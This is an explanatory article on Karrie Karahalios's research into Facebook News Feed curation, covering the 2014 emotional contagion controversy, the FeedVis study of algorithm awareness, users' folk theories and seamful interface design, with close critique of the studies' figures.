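# Karrie Karahalios on algorithm awareness, seamful design and outside audits of platforms

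## Karahalios, the Facebook News Feed and the controversy of 2014

Karrie Karahalios is an American computer scientist who studies how people use and understand the software that selects what they see online. Her field, human-computer interaction, covers how people behave with computers and how to design systems that suit them. Since 2014 she has argued, usually with co-authors, that users deserve to know when an algorithm selects their feed, that interfaces should show some of how it works, and that outsiders should be able to test the platforms. Much of the early evidence came from Facebook, whose handling of its users' feeds became a public scandal in the summer of 2014.

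Karahalios earned four degrees at MIT, ending with a doctorate from the Media Lab in 2004, and then taught computer science at the University of Illinois for about two decades. She returned to the Media Lab as a full professor in September 2025, according to MIT Media Lab's *Karrie Karahalios*. Besides her research on feeds, she made visualization tools with speech and education professors to help autistic children and their parents, according to the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' *Karahalios selected as a 2019 ACM Distinguished Member* (2019).

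Karahalios did the Facebook research with several regular collaborators. Christian Sandvig, a communication scholar at the University of Michigan, studies internet infrastructure and policy. Cedric Langbort is an aerospace engineer at the University of Illinois. Kevin Hamilton and Motahhare Eslami both worked at Illinois's Center for People and Infrastructures, which Karahalios co-founded in 2011. Eslami was the first author of the group's best-known study of Facebook users.

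### How Facebook fills a News Feed

A feed is a list of posts that a website or app refreshes each time someone opens it. Facebook launched its version, the News Feed, in 2006. It draws on posts from a user's friends, the Pages they follow and the groups they have joined, usually far more than they could read. In August 2013 Lars Backstrom, the engineering manager in charge of ranking, said the median user had 1,500 potential stories a day and Facebook inserted about 300 of them, according to Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed*. The software that chooses the posts and puts them in order is called a curation algorithm.

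Mosseri (2018) explained the process on Facebook's behalf in *News Feed Ranking in Three Minutes Flat*. The software starts with an inventory of all the posts available to the user. It combines these with signals, which are data points that may affect the ranking, and predicts things like how likely the user is to comment on a post or share it with a friend. Each post gets a relevancy score, and the most relevant posts go to the top. The signals can be as minute as the number of seconds a user has spent on status updates in the past 14 days, which is listed in Meta's current description, *Facebook Feed AI system*.

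Two people with identical friends would therefore still see different feeds, and neither had a standard version to compare theirs with. Hamilton, Karahalios and colleagues (2014), in *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness*, attributed the differences between feeds to each user's account settings, social network and past use. Facebook also kept revising the software, so a user who looked twice could not be sure that the same process had produced both pages.

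Facebook gave a reason for ranking posts in 2013, reporting that people read fewer stories and left fewer likes and comments when it showed posts in chronological order (company post quoted in Blackman, 2013, *How does Facebook decide what to show you*). Those figures measure activity, and users disagreed about quality. In the Social Media Collective's *Show and tell algorithmic culture* (2014), Sandvig described asking groups of people to switch between the two settings Facebook then offered, "Top Stories" and "Most Recent". Many found the ranked list much more interesting, but many others found it worse. Some exclaimed that they had forgotten a certain friend was on Facebook.

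Studying the filtering from outside required data, and at the time Facebook supplied some through its application programming interface (API), a channel through which outside software requests data from a platform. Once a user had logged in to a researcher's application, it could request the posts in that user's feed and then, friend by friend, the posts visible on each friend's page. In *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]* (2015), Eslami, Rickman, Karahalios and colleagues used those two requests to build FeedVis, a tool that showed the lists side by side.

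### The emotional contagion study

Researchers inside Facebook could do much more than compare lists. In June 2014, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock reported an experiment on the News Feed in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Adam Kramer worked on Facebook's data science team. Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory had been his graduate student there when the study took place. They wanted to know whether people pick up emotions from their friends' posts without direct contact. For one week in January 2012, they altered the feeds of 689,003 people who used Facebook in English.

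The experiment withheld some posts containing positive words from one group of users' feeds and some posts containing negative words from another's. A word-counting program sorted the posts, classing a post as positive if it contained at least one positive word. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10% to 90% chance, depending on the user, of being left out of the feed on a given viewing. It stayed on the friend's own page and could appear in the feed at another time. Because positive words appeared in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%, withholding positive posts removed more of a feed. The researchers therefore gave each condition its own control group, whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random.

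Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in what people wrote. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Among users who saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. These effects are tiny. Cohen's d, which measures a difference relative to the ordinary variation between people, was at most 0.02, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small. Kramer and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that Facebook's scale made up for it. They calculated that even their weakest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3% fewer words overall, a larger change that drew less attention.

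Facebook asked none of these users for explicit permission. The authors wrote that users gave informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy, as everyone does when opening an account. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

The paper went online on June 2 and the outcry came at the end of the month. Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, called the experiment a symptom of "a much wider failure to think about ethics, power and consent", in a tweet that Dazed's *Facebook apologises for emotionally manipulative study* reproduced. The privacy activist Lauren Weinstein wondered publicly whether the manipulation had killed anyone, given how many depressed people use the site. *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry* (Goel, 2014) also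 quoted the technology analyst Brian Blau, who thought Facebook had done nothing illegal but should have told its users.

Facebook answered that its 1.28 billion monthly users had given blanket consent as a condition of using the service. Kramer offered a fuller defence in a June 29 post, which nettime's Winston Smith (2014) copied in full in *Facebook's Mood Study*. He wrote that the team had wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out, and had also feared that gloomy posts might drive people away from Facebook. He put the effect at one fewer emotional word per thousand. He apologized for the way the paper had described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, but not for running the test without asking. He also allowed that the benefits might not have justified the anxiety.

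The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* let the paper stand but attached a warning. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma (2014), the journal's editor-in-chief, noted that its policy follows the US federal rules on human subjects, under which researchers should in most cases obtain informed consent and let people opt out. Those rules did not bind Facebook, a private company, and did not forbid the researchers to use its data. Verma wrote that it was "nevertheless a matter of concern" that the data collection might not have been fully consistent with those principles. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, cited the ethical problem when they chose to look for contagion on Twitter by observing users, without changing what anyone saw.

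In *Algorithm Awareness*, an op-ed that October, Karahalios (2014) took the outcry as a sign that few people understand how algorithms shape what they experience. The outcry is ambiguous evidence for that, because someone who knew how ranking worked could still have objected just as loudly to being put in a psychological experiment without being asked.

The feed came under criticism again that August. Nieman Lab's *Ferguson and the power of a free internet* (2014) reported that Zeynep Tufekci, a professor at the University of North Carolina, had written that Facebook's algorithms obscured the early news from Ferguson, Missouri, while Twitter brought it to national attention. Karahalios had no visible part in that dispute, and her op-ed mentions only the emotion study. Her comments to the press about Facebook's "trending news" feed, in Grainger College of Engineering's *Facebook bias*, concern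 a later controversy.

### The research that came before the scandal

Karahalios's criticism of hidden algorithms predates the outcry over the emotion study. She, Sandvig, Hamilton and Langbort presented "Re-Centering Algorithms" at a New York University conference in March 2013. According to Matias (2014), in *A Social Science Audit for Facebook’s News Feed*, their group's study of Facebook users ran from April to November of that year, with a follow-up in June 2014. *A Path to Understanding the Effects of Algorithm Awareness* appeared at a conference in Toronto that opened on April 26, 2014, two months before the outcry.

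Hamilton and colleagues began that paper with a party. Most of the guests were professors or held doctorates in fields other than computer science, and hardly any of them knew that Facebook filtered their feeds. "Why in the world would they do that?" asked a prize-winning professor of medicine. From there the paper moves to four questions for research:

1. How can a study proceed when the researchers have limited access to the algorithm?
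2. Where, when and how do users become aware of algorithms?
3. How does what users perceive turn into knowledge of the process?
4. How much does accurate knowledge matter to use?

The paper reported that the group's ongoing work suggested that less than 25% of regular Facebook users knew that the site curated or filtered their feeds, and that even fewer knew how to influence it. It gave this provisional estimate in parentheses, without a sample size or the survey's wording. In the later laboratory study, 37.5% of the 40 participants were aware of the filtering. Neither figure can be generalized to all Facebook users, though both suggest that only a minority knew.

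The four authors saw several obstacles to getting access to the algorithm. Researchers who work with a company may have conflicts of interest, and those who try to reconstruct its software from outside may breach its terms of service. The algorithm is also a trade secret and changes while researchers study it. The four authors therefore proposed starting with users. One model was the work of the urban planner Kevin Lynch, who asked city dwellers to sketch their surroundings from memory and learned from the sketches which features they noticed. Another was a box with two switches and two lamps that the cyberneticist Ross Ashby built in the 1950s. Ashby challenged his students to work out how the switches controlled the lamps. This was impossible without opening the box, but the students learned about the process of deduction by trying. In the same way, a researcher could draw a rough map of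 the algorithm with Facebook users and learn something even if the map was wrong.

The paper is also mild about Facebook. It acknowledges that opaque technology can do political and social harm, but says its approach "refrains from assuming malfeasance" where a system is opaque. It argues that opacity has many causes. A company may be protecting its intellectual property, an authority may want to keep a process out of public view, and some systems are too complex to see into. Eric Baumer, a Cornell researcher who wrote the commentary that accompanied the paper, gave an example of such complexity. Google's app store had once listed a tool for locating sex offenders as "related" to Grindr, a dating app for gay men, and some of Google's own engineers said they could not fully explain why. Baumer also concluded from the case that researchers might learn more by asking what users take an algorithm's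 results to mean than by testing whether they know how it works.

Writing alone, Sandvig went further than the joint paper. In a reply to a reader of his March 2014 post, he rejected the idea that feeds mirror their users, and wrote that widely used algorithms turn what people produce toward the platform's goals.

The scandal did draw attention to a question that Karahalios's group had been asking for more than a year. In the October op-ed, she wrote that the question of how to make sense of hidden algorithms had "gained resonance" with the emotion study. On July 22, the date of the journal issue that carried Verma's expression of concern, Karahalios, Sandvig and Langbort spoke at Harvard's Berkman Center about how outsiders might investigate the News Feed. In *Uncovering Algorithms*, the announcement for the talk, Sandvig and colleagues (2014) argued that researchers, users and the public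 "might legitimately need to know" how such algorithms operate.

When consent came up in the discussion, Karahalios explained, by Matias's account, that every participant in the group's study had come to the laboratory and signed a form before using its application. This was a real difference from what Facebook had done, though the application also collected posts by participants' friends, who were not present. An audience member asked whether anyone could use such a tool to see their own unfiltered feed. Karahalios said yes, and that the team planned to release the software soon.

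## Why users should know that an algorithm selects their feed

Algorithm awareness means knowing that a curation algorithm exists. It differs from knowing how the algorithm works, being able to change what it does, or consenting to it. Eslami and Karahalios (2017) made part of this distinction in *Investigating Users' Understanding of Invisible Algorithms and Designing around It*, where they wrote that black-box systems can keep users from understanding how an algorithm works, or even from knowing that one exists.

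People can have any of these without the others. A Facebook user with about 900 friends told the group's interviewers that only about 30 of them seemed to turn up in the feed, and said, "there's something going on, I just don't know what it is exactly". This person was aware of the filtering but could not have explained the ranking. Another user knew about the filtering and accepted it in exchange for a free service. The people in the emotional contagion study had never heard of the experiment, but Facebook maintained that they had consented to it.

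### From benefit to desert

The group's case for awareness comes down to five steps:

1. Curation shapes what people believe about others, because they treat the feed as a record of what their friends are doing.
2. Many users do not know that curation happens.
3. Without that knowledge they make harmful mistakes, such as deciding that a friend has dropped them.
4. Awareness corrects these mistakes and gives users back some control.
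5. So someone should tell them.

The first four steps are factual claims that a study can test. The fifth also relies on the moral assumption that whoever runs a feed should prevent such mistakes if telling people about the algorithm would be enough to do so. If awareness helped no one, the argument would fail, unless users have a right to the information anyway.

Karahalios used both kinds of reason in her October 2014 op-ed, though most of it is about benefit. She reported that participants in her group's study came to value the feeds they had curated themselves, and that months later many said they felt empowered. She concluded that it is important to help people take control. In the last sentence she wrote, "We deserve to understand the power that algorithms hold over us", and added "for better or worse", which suggests that the claim would stand even if understanding made nobody happier.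 She gave no separate argument for this claim. She also moved from awareness to understanding and control, which are larger demands.

### The FeedVis study

The evidence comes from Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, a paper with eight authors, including Karahalios. They recruited 40 people in and around Champaign, Illinois, by quota sampling, aiming to match national proportions for gender, age, race or ethnicity, and socioeconomic status. Karahalios called the sample "closely representative" of US demographics in the op-ed, but 21 of the 40 participants worked or studied at the University of Illinois, and all but one used Facebook at least once a day.

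The interviewers tested awareness indirectly because a direct question would have given the answer away. They asked each participant to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story that all her friends could see, and then asked whether it would appear in the participant's News Feed. Twenty-five people thought it would. When they missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or visiting too rarely. The other 15 said that Facebook might leave Sarah's story out.

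The 62.5% of participants counted as unaware may have included some who were unsure. One of the 25 said "I bet it would be on my News Feed" and expected to catch it "probably". Matias's account of the group's Harvard talk describes the 62.5% as "not aware or uncertain", whereas the paper's abstract describes them as not aware at all. The sample was also too small to establish that most Facebook users were unaware. Even if the researchers had drawn the 40 participants at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 76%. The Washington Post nonetheless used the 62.5% figure in June 2015 as evidence of a "major misconception" about the News Feed, in an item that Grainger College of Engineering's *Social media algorithms* (2015) reprinted.

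The aware participants used the site differently from the unaware. They visited it 27 times a day on average, against 7 for the unaware, and they all posted at least occasionally. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, perhaps because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post reaches. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference. Twelve of the aware participants had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others, and seven had reasoned that with so much material there had to be a filter. Only three had learned of the filter from other people or the news.

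Eslami and colleagues concluded that people without outside information about the algorithm have to engage actively with the feed to discover it, because looking at its results is not enough. The study cannot show whether awareness or active engagement came first, because someone who knows about the filter has a reason to start changing settings. Active use also did not guarantee awareness. Only six participants had never adjusted their feeds, so 19 of the 25 unaware people had used at least one of Facebook's settings without realizing that the company was already filtering their posts.

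The researchers then opened FeedVis, which had four views:

- **Content View:** two columns covering a week or less. The left column listed every post the participant could have found by visiting friends' pages, and the right column listed those in the News Feed. Posts in both had a blue background, so the hidden ones stood out in white.
- **Friend View:** friends in three groups, according to how many of their posts got through. "Rarely shown" meant 0–10%, "sometimes shown" 45–55% and "mostly shown" 90–100%.
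- **Friend Rearrangement View:** the same groups, with the option of moving friends between them.
- **Content Rearrangement View:** ten shown and ten hidden posts, picked at random, which the participant could switch.

Fifteen of the unaware participants were very surprised by the length of the left column. One compared the experience to waking up in "the Matrix". Karahalios later told a Google conference that the full list was three times as long as the feed, according to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*, whose author warned that the notes were unreliable.

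### Misread friendships

The Content View could correct a participant's mistaken belief that a friend had hidden a post from them. A post hidden by the friend would have appeared in neither column. A white post on the left was therefore one the friend had been willing to share, so the friend was not the reason it was missing from the feed.

Eleven participants who had been unaware of the algorithm found that they had been wrong about friends who never appeared in their feeds. Seven had assumed that these friends did not post. One knew that a friend had family troubles and supposed she had closed her account. Others had drawn conclusions about the friendship itself. One woman, whose words became the paper's title, had never seen a certain friend post anything and had always assumed "that I wasn't really that close to that person". Some had believed that friends had dropped them over politics.

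The group argues that hiding a news story only makes the reader miss some news, while hiding a friend's posts makes the silence look like the friend's own choice. Friends can lose out too. One participant came across a hidden post from someone who seemed to need support and said she would have replied if she had seen it at the time.

It is hard to say how many participants were hurt by believing that friends had excluded them. The abstract says participants "often" blamed missing posts on friends excluding them, but Eslami and colleagues don't report how many felt excluded, and thinking that a friend rarely posts is a fairly harmless error. They also suggest, as an extreme case, that whenever a Facebook developer adjusts a parameter, someone somewhere may wrongly "believe themselves to be unloved", but the study doesn't measure this.

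Knowing about the algorithm may also lead users to make new mistakes. One participant wrote afterwards that she felt "less snubbed" when her posts got little response, because she now knew that not everyone saw them. Her relief may have been justified, but FeedVis showed participants only what was missing from their own feeds, so she could not tell from it whether a friend had seen a post and ignored it.

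### What participants wanted changed

Nineteen participants, including some who had already known about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the missing posts. Nine thought it was not Facebook's place to choose for them. Yet 21 came to appreciate the filtering during the session. Many of the hidden posts were birthday messages and other exchanges between friends that did not involve the participants. "Honestly I have nothing to change which I'm surprised!" said one, who had expected to find that Facebook had got everything wrong.

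The two rearrangement views help explain the mixed reaction. On average, participants moved 43% of their friends to a different group but switched only 17% of the posts, or three or four out of 20. Eslami and colleagues took the first figure as proof that the algorithm failed to capture strong feelings about friends. The two figures are not directly comparable, because friends were sorted into three groups while posts were either shown or hidden. The three groups also left out friends with, for example, 30% or 70% of their posts shown, so the 43% probably does not cover all of a participant's friends. Still, the gap makes sense. One man thought his brother belonged in the "mostly shown" group, and someone can feel that way about a brother without wanting to read everything he posts.

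### What changed after the study

Thirty of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Eslami and colleagues write that they sent it two to six months after the sessions, although Matias's dates would put it at least six months after the last session. They report that 83% of the 30 (25 people) had changed how they used Facebook and that nine people had changed nothing, but these counts add up to 34, four more than the number who replied.

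If the nine is right, 21 people, or 70%, changed something. The same number said they had begun to manipulate what they saw, mostly by changing settings or interacting differently with friends. Another passage mentions four who had started experimenting with the site. Adding them gives 25, so the higher figure may count four people twice, but the paper does not explain it. Ten others never replied, and people with nothing to report have less reason to answer. If none of the ten changed anything, the share falls to 62.5% of the original 40 on the higher count and 52.5% on the lower.

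These results are self-reported, and the email that asked for them suggested possible answers. It asked whether people had changed anything and gave two examples: liking more posts, and switching from "Top Stories" to "Most Recent". Most of those who had started using settings reported making that switch, and some people reported liking more posts. The study had no control group, as the paper acknowledges, so nobody knows how many people would have given the same answers after a long conversation about Facebook without FeedVis. Facebook's settings also kept changing over those months.

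Satisfaction with the News Feed changed less. Twenty-four of the 30 participants were as satisfied as before or more so, and six were less satisfied. The paper claims in its discussion that knowledge of the algorithm "increased satisfaction with the product". The published numbers cannot support this, because they combine people who became more satisfied with people whose satisfaction did not change.

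Another objection is that the left column was itself filtered. In the op-ed, Karahalios described it as the "unadulterated feed", free of algorithmic curation. At the Harvard talk, an audience member, Chris Peterson, pointed out that it left out posts that Facebook's spam filter had caught or that users had reported. Sandvig replied that the team had no way to get those. Facebook's interface also failed to return a few posts that the researchers expected. So FeedVis compared a heavily filtered list with a lightly filtered one. This makes any estimate of how much Facebook withheld less reliable, but FeedVis still showed that Facebook withheld something, which is all users need to know to be aware of the filtering.

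### Welfare or autonomy

If most users end up about as satisfied as they were before, a company could reasonably ask why it should tell them about the algorithm. Disclosure surprises and upsets users, who then mostly decide that the filter is fine. It could still help them by correcting mistaken beliefs about friends, which can hurt without affecting how users rate the News Feed. But the study didn't measure that hurt or whether any friendship improved.

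The case therefore has to rest more on autonomy, meaning people's ability to run their lives based on true beliefs about things that matter to them. The unaware participants thought they were seeing everything their friends posted, and they acted on that belief. People who do not know about the filter cannot object to it, correct for it or knowingly accept it. Newspaper readers, by contrast, know that editors choose the stories, even if they do not know how.

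One participant, whose remark gave the paper its title, stopped using Facebook after the study. She wrote that Facebook had made her feel "like I was being lied to" by neither showing her everything nor being open about its choices. It is hard to say whether leaving improved her welfare, but the disclosure served her autonomy, because she learned something she cared about and acted on it. It also served the autonomy of the 21 participants who came to appreciate the filter, since they could now accept it knowingly.

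Respect for users' autonomy does not determine how much they need to know. A single sentence at the top of the feed saying that Facebook selects the posts they see would have corrected the basic mistake that the 25 made about Sarah's story, but it would not have told them which friends' posts they were missing.

### How many users know now

In *Algorithm Agency, Awareness, and Accountability*, an undated abstract for a later talk, Karahalios still asked whether people know that algorithmic systems exist. Recent surveys suggest that most now do. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reported in its *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report* (2025) that 85% of UK internet users in 2024 claimed to know that sites and apps use algorithms to tailor what they see, up from 81% a year earlier. Even among people over 65, the figure was 78%. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) describes a smaller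 survey of 100 users of streaming, music or social platforms. The vast majority believed that their own behaviour affected their future recommendations. Researchers have begun to treat unawareness as a thing of the past, and *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) lists it as a finding of "early work".

The British figure probably overstates awareness somewhat. Saying yes to a survey question about algorithms is easier than applying the idea to Sarah's post, and Ofcom's own tests show that people can be less able than they claim. While 82% of online adults were confident that they could recognize advertising, only 51% of search engine users could correctly explain why sponsored links came first. The British figure is also hard to compare directly with the FeedVis result, because one comes from Britain in 2024 and the other from Illinois in 2013. But the overstatement would have to be enormous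 to bring 85% down to the 37.5% of the FeedVis sample who were aware. The finding that most users are unaware no longer holds, at least in Britain.

The link between awareness and active use also looks uncertain. According to Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 61% of UK social media users actively posted, shared or commented in 2024. Only 15% of internet users that year did not claim to know about algorithms, so many of the people who never posted must have known about them. Chung (2025), in *When knowing more means doing less*, found the opposite of the FeedVis pattern. Among 348 Americans aged 18 to 25, those who used social media most scored lower on a scale that combined awareness of algorithms with knowledge of how they work. Chung suggests that people who grew up with feeds may take them for granted.

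Far fewer people understand how the algorithms work. In 2018, 53% of American adults on Facebook told the Pew Research Center that they did not understand well why their feeds included some posts and not others, Fortune (2018) reported. For Cybersmile's *Forced Feed* (2026), a polling firm surveyed 2,000 people in Britain in October 2025, and 40% said they did not understand how social media algorithms work. Only 36% felt in control of what they saw, and 69% wanted more insight into how the algorithm decides. Cybersmile campaigns on the issue, but Lisbon Council's *Attitudes Towards Social Media Algorithms* (2025) similarly found that 68% of teenagers surveyed in five EU countries wanted more control. Karahalios had already told the Huffington Post in October 2015 that people did not use Facebook's controls "because they're hidden", as quoted in Grainger College of Engineering's *Uncovering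 online algorithms* (2015).

Knowing in general that an algorithm selects their feed may also do little for users while they read it. The experiment in *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that people favoured posts placed higher in a feed without consciously recognizing that rank influenced them.

Chung's survey raises a harder problem for the fourth step of the argument, that awareness restores control. Respondents who scored higher on awareness and knowledge trusted social media content less, but they were also less inclined to correct misinformation. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and a one-off survey cannot show that knowledge caused the reluctance. Chung suggests the explanation is "algorithmic cynicism", a feeling that nothing an individual does will make a difference, but the survey did not measure it. Correcting strangers also differs from adjusting one's own feed, as the FeedVis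 participants said they did. Those participants, though, had just spent up to three hours with a tool that let them move friends and posts around, and most people who know about the algorithm today have never had anything like it.

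## Why interfaces should show some of their workings

A user can know that an algorithm selects the feed without knowing why a particular post is missing from it. Karahalios and her collaborators came to think that the feed itself should include some clues. They borrowed the idea from research on the small computers that engineers in the 1990s expected to build into everyday surroundings.

### Seams and where the word comes from

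Mark Weiser, who worked at the research laboratory Xerox PARC, called this prospect ubiquitous computing. "A good tool is an invisible tool", he wrote in 1994. Companies such as IBM adopted the goal as seamless design, which hides a system's workings so that it feels effortless to use. Weiser thought seamlessness was misguided. He feared it would make every tool the same, and asked for systems with "beautiful seams" instead.

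A seam is a visible hint about part of what the automation is doing. Seamful design shows some seams on purpose so that users can notice, question and adjust the system. Chalmers and MacColl used a mobile phone as an example in *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003). Its bars show the signal strength, so a caller with one bar knows to move. The phone also switches between network cells as its owner travels, which most people neither see nor want to see. Some phones could display the current cell, however, and one of the two researchers had turned that feature on. Someone with a weak signal could then walk to a spot where the phone would switch to a better cell.

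Hiding a seam can mislead people. Chalmers and MacColl built a system that let a museum visitor with a handheld computer share a tour with people online. It showed the visitor as a precise point on a map, but the sensor was inexact and the point sometimes jumped by up to two metres, which confused the people online. Chalmers and MacColl decided that they had been "excessively seamless" and that a blurred area might have served better. In a chase game on the streets of Sheffield, by contrast, runners learned from experience where satellite positioning was poor. By the second day they were waiting for their online opponents where it worked well.

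Chalmers and MacColl did not think seams were always good. They saw a continuum and warned that letting users adapt a system may be a bad choice where law, medicine or education calls for consistency. Chalmers developed the idea with Galani in *Seamful Interweaving* (2004), which Karahalios's group later cited.

On a social feed, a seam might be a line stating that the software had left out four posts by a certain friend. Published code would not reveal this, because it describes a general procedure, and a user would also need the data. A help page is general too, and users have to leave the feed to find it. A settings menu lets users change something but may not show them what the change did.

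### How the group came to favour seams

In April 2014, Hamilton and colleagues set out the arguments for seamless and seamful design without choosing between them. Supporters of seamless design held that if designers have the right model of how people behave, users never need to know what the software is doing. Supporters of seams answered that such models are often inadequate, and that people who can see the seams are freer to experiment and to find uses nobody planned. They also made the political argument that exposing choices designers may have settled, such as which information an app passes to third parties, lets the public debate them again. Designers of electronic voting machines had another reason to show seams, since voters may not trust a count that nobody explains to them.

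The paper's example of Ross Ashby's box can also help with the design question. Ashby's students could not see the wiring, but they could see both switches and both lamps, so they could observe all sixteen combinations. A Facebook user sees only the posts the algorithm selected, which is like trying to solve Ashby's puzzle with one lamp covered.

A year later the group was still weighing two ways to reveal the algorithm. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, described FeedVis as a "temporary x-ray" from outside the platform, which would leave the feed itself seamless and spare users a stream of explanations. The other way was to build feedback into everyday use, with adjustments whose effects users could predict. They leaned towards the second, arguing that people who engage with the process feel they can influence its results. They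 doubted that explaining the algorithm in full would teach anyone much, given the number of features involved, and thought help pages often failed because users did not know about them and found too little there.

In *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), Eslami, Karahalios and five colleagues cautiously favored seamful design, concluding that showing automated processes may complicate an interface but may also make it easier to use.

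The group made this shift without running a new experiment. The 2016 paper draws on the same interviews with 40 Facebook users as the 2015 paper, so it can't count as an independent replication. In 2015 the group had set aside the participants' theories for later work. It had also called FeedVis an x-ray, and now described it as an interface that incorporated seams. Both descriptions are fair, but FeedVis showed people up to a week of hidden posts in a laboratory, with an interviewer beside them, and a one-line hint that someone scrolls past on a bus might have much less effect.

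### Ten folk theories

The 2016 study asked how people explain the algorithm to themselves. The researchers interviewed participants before, during and after their time with FeedVis, and identified ten folk theories, meaning users' own informal explanations of how the system works. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* listed them with examples:

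| Theory | What users believed |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | The more you interact with a friend, the more of their posts you see. |
| Global Popularity | Posts with many likes and comments reach more people. |
| Format | The type of post matters. One user thought plain text travelled further than photos or video. |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as members of the same rugby group. |
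| Original Content | A photo you upload yourself spreads further than one you share from another page. |
| Control Panel | Your settings shape the feed, for instance when you hide horoscopes. |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | People who post constantly can bury everyone else. |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook is all-seeing and can detect things like your politics. |
| Fresh Blood | New friends appear more often. |
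| Randomness | Facebook picks a share of each friend's posts by chance. |

The paper's title comes from a user who applied the first theory. This person liked posts to show approval, then hid them to avoid hearing about the subject all the time.

A folk theory can be wrong and still be useful. According to Quartz, the group drew a comparison with Willett Kempton's 1986 study of how people use home thermostats. Some people treated the thermostat as a switch that keeps a room at a set temperature, which is roughly correct. Others wrongly treated it as a tap that lets in more heat the further they turn it, yet in some cases they used less energy.

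Wrong theories can also hurt other people. The 2015 paper cites research on users who blocked new mothers because they thought the women posted too many baby photos. The photos filled the feed because its ranking favored popular posts.

Participants who saw the seams in FeedVis quickly developed theories and made plans based on them. In May 2016 Karahalios told the press that the interface had prompted people to try things "that they wouldn't have thought of before", according to Grainger College of Engineering. But when the researchers asked how participants would change their feeds, the participants used only the Personal Engagement and Control Panel theories. Eight of the 40 couldn't think of a way to do it. When asked how she would get a story by her cousin into her feed, one woman said, "If they told me what to do, I would do it!"

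Karahalios drew a design lesson from this in a 2017 talk at a conference run by PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI. According to Joho the Blog's *[liveblog][PAIR] Karrie Karahalios*, whose notes are admittedly unreliable, she considered those two theories the useful ones because users could act on them, but thought the tools for doing so were poor. She proposed giving people probes for testing an algorithm and designing seams that would lead users to theories they could act on.

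A theory's usefulness depends on the task, however. The popularity theory doesn't much help someone who wants to see more of a cousin's posts, but it could help someone who wants to reach more people. Four of the participants who already knew about the algorithm had tried to influence other people's feeds, for example by commenting on their own posts to spread them further. The reports of the study describe what people planned and believed, but not whether their plans worked.

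### A missing post, shown three ways

Suppose a woman's cousin posts that she is going into hospital, and Facebook's software leaves the post out of the woman's feed.

A seamless feed does not mark the gap. The woman sees posts from other people and assumes that her cousin has been quiet or, as some FeedVis participants did, that the two of them have drifted apart.

A seam here could be a small line under the cousin's name that reads "Showing 1 of 5 posts this week". The woman would learn that her cousin has been posting and that the software left out four posts. She could then visit the cousin's page and read about the hospital. She would not know why the software left out the posts, and might invent a theory, but she would no longer blame her cousin.

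Finally, the interface could include a "Show all" control beside the line. After pressing it, she can tell whether it works by checking whether the line shows "5 of 5" the following week or still shows "1 of 5". Without the seam, she would have to guess, because she can't count posts that she never sees.

### Clutter and cheating

Showing an interface's workings can clutter it. By Facebook's own figures from 2013, its software left out an average of roughly 1,200 stories a day for each user, and a feed that announced each of them would defeat the purpose of filtering. A weekly count for each friend would take up much less room, but Facebook would still have to decide which facts to include, and it has reasons to leave out anything that makes the feed look bad.

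Seams might also help people cheat. Eslamimehdiabadi (2019) acknowledges that platforms keep algorithms opaque partly to stop malicious users from gaming them. Motahhare Eslami wrote this dissertation, *Participating and designing around algorithmic socio-technical systems*, under her full surname, with Karahalios as adviser. People try to game opaque algorithms anyway. According to research that the 2015 paper cites, some teenagers added product names to their posts because they believed that Facebook favoured commercial keywords. One FeedVis participant began liking her own posts to make them more visible.

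The risk depends on what a seam discloses. A spammer would learn a lot from a line explaining that comments count for more than likes, but very little from a line telling a reader that four of her cousin's posts are missing. Facebook evidently thought the risk acceptable for the managers of its pages, since it already told them how many people each post reached, which is feedback that someone trying to game the ranking would want.

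### Theories that nobody can check

A harder objection is that seams only replace one set of guesses with another. The user in the example knows that four posts are missing, but her explanation is still a folk theory because she can't check it against the code. The researchers are not much better placed. Hamilton and colleagues quoted the anthropologist Nick Seaver, who had noted that taking a technology apart from outside may show how it works but is less useful for explaining "how it came to work that way". Users could have a correct account of the ranking and still not know what Facebook's engineers were trying to achieve.

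In defence, the group argues that a theory can be useful without being true. Hamilton and colleagues noted that researchers in the field had largely given up on accurate mental models and now judged models by their usefulness. The thermostat example supports this, but a false theory is easier to get by with there, because people who turn the thermostat up soon feel warmer and it works the same way next winter. A change to Facebook's settings might take effect only after a delay, while friends' new posts altered the feed anyway. DeVito (2021) observed that a theory that once worked can also fail later, because platforms change and give users few cues that they have. People who rely on such theories to decide what is safe to post may face harassment or physical threats if they are wrong.

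In *Embracing Seamfulness and Uncertainty in Designing around Hidden Algorithms*, Eslami and Karahalios (2019) make uncertainty part of the design. The interface they describe prompts people to engage with the algorithm and gain an overall understanding that is "not necessarily certain". They see both benefits and drawbacks for users in this uncertainty.

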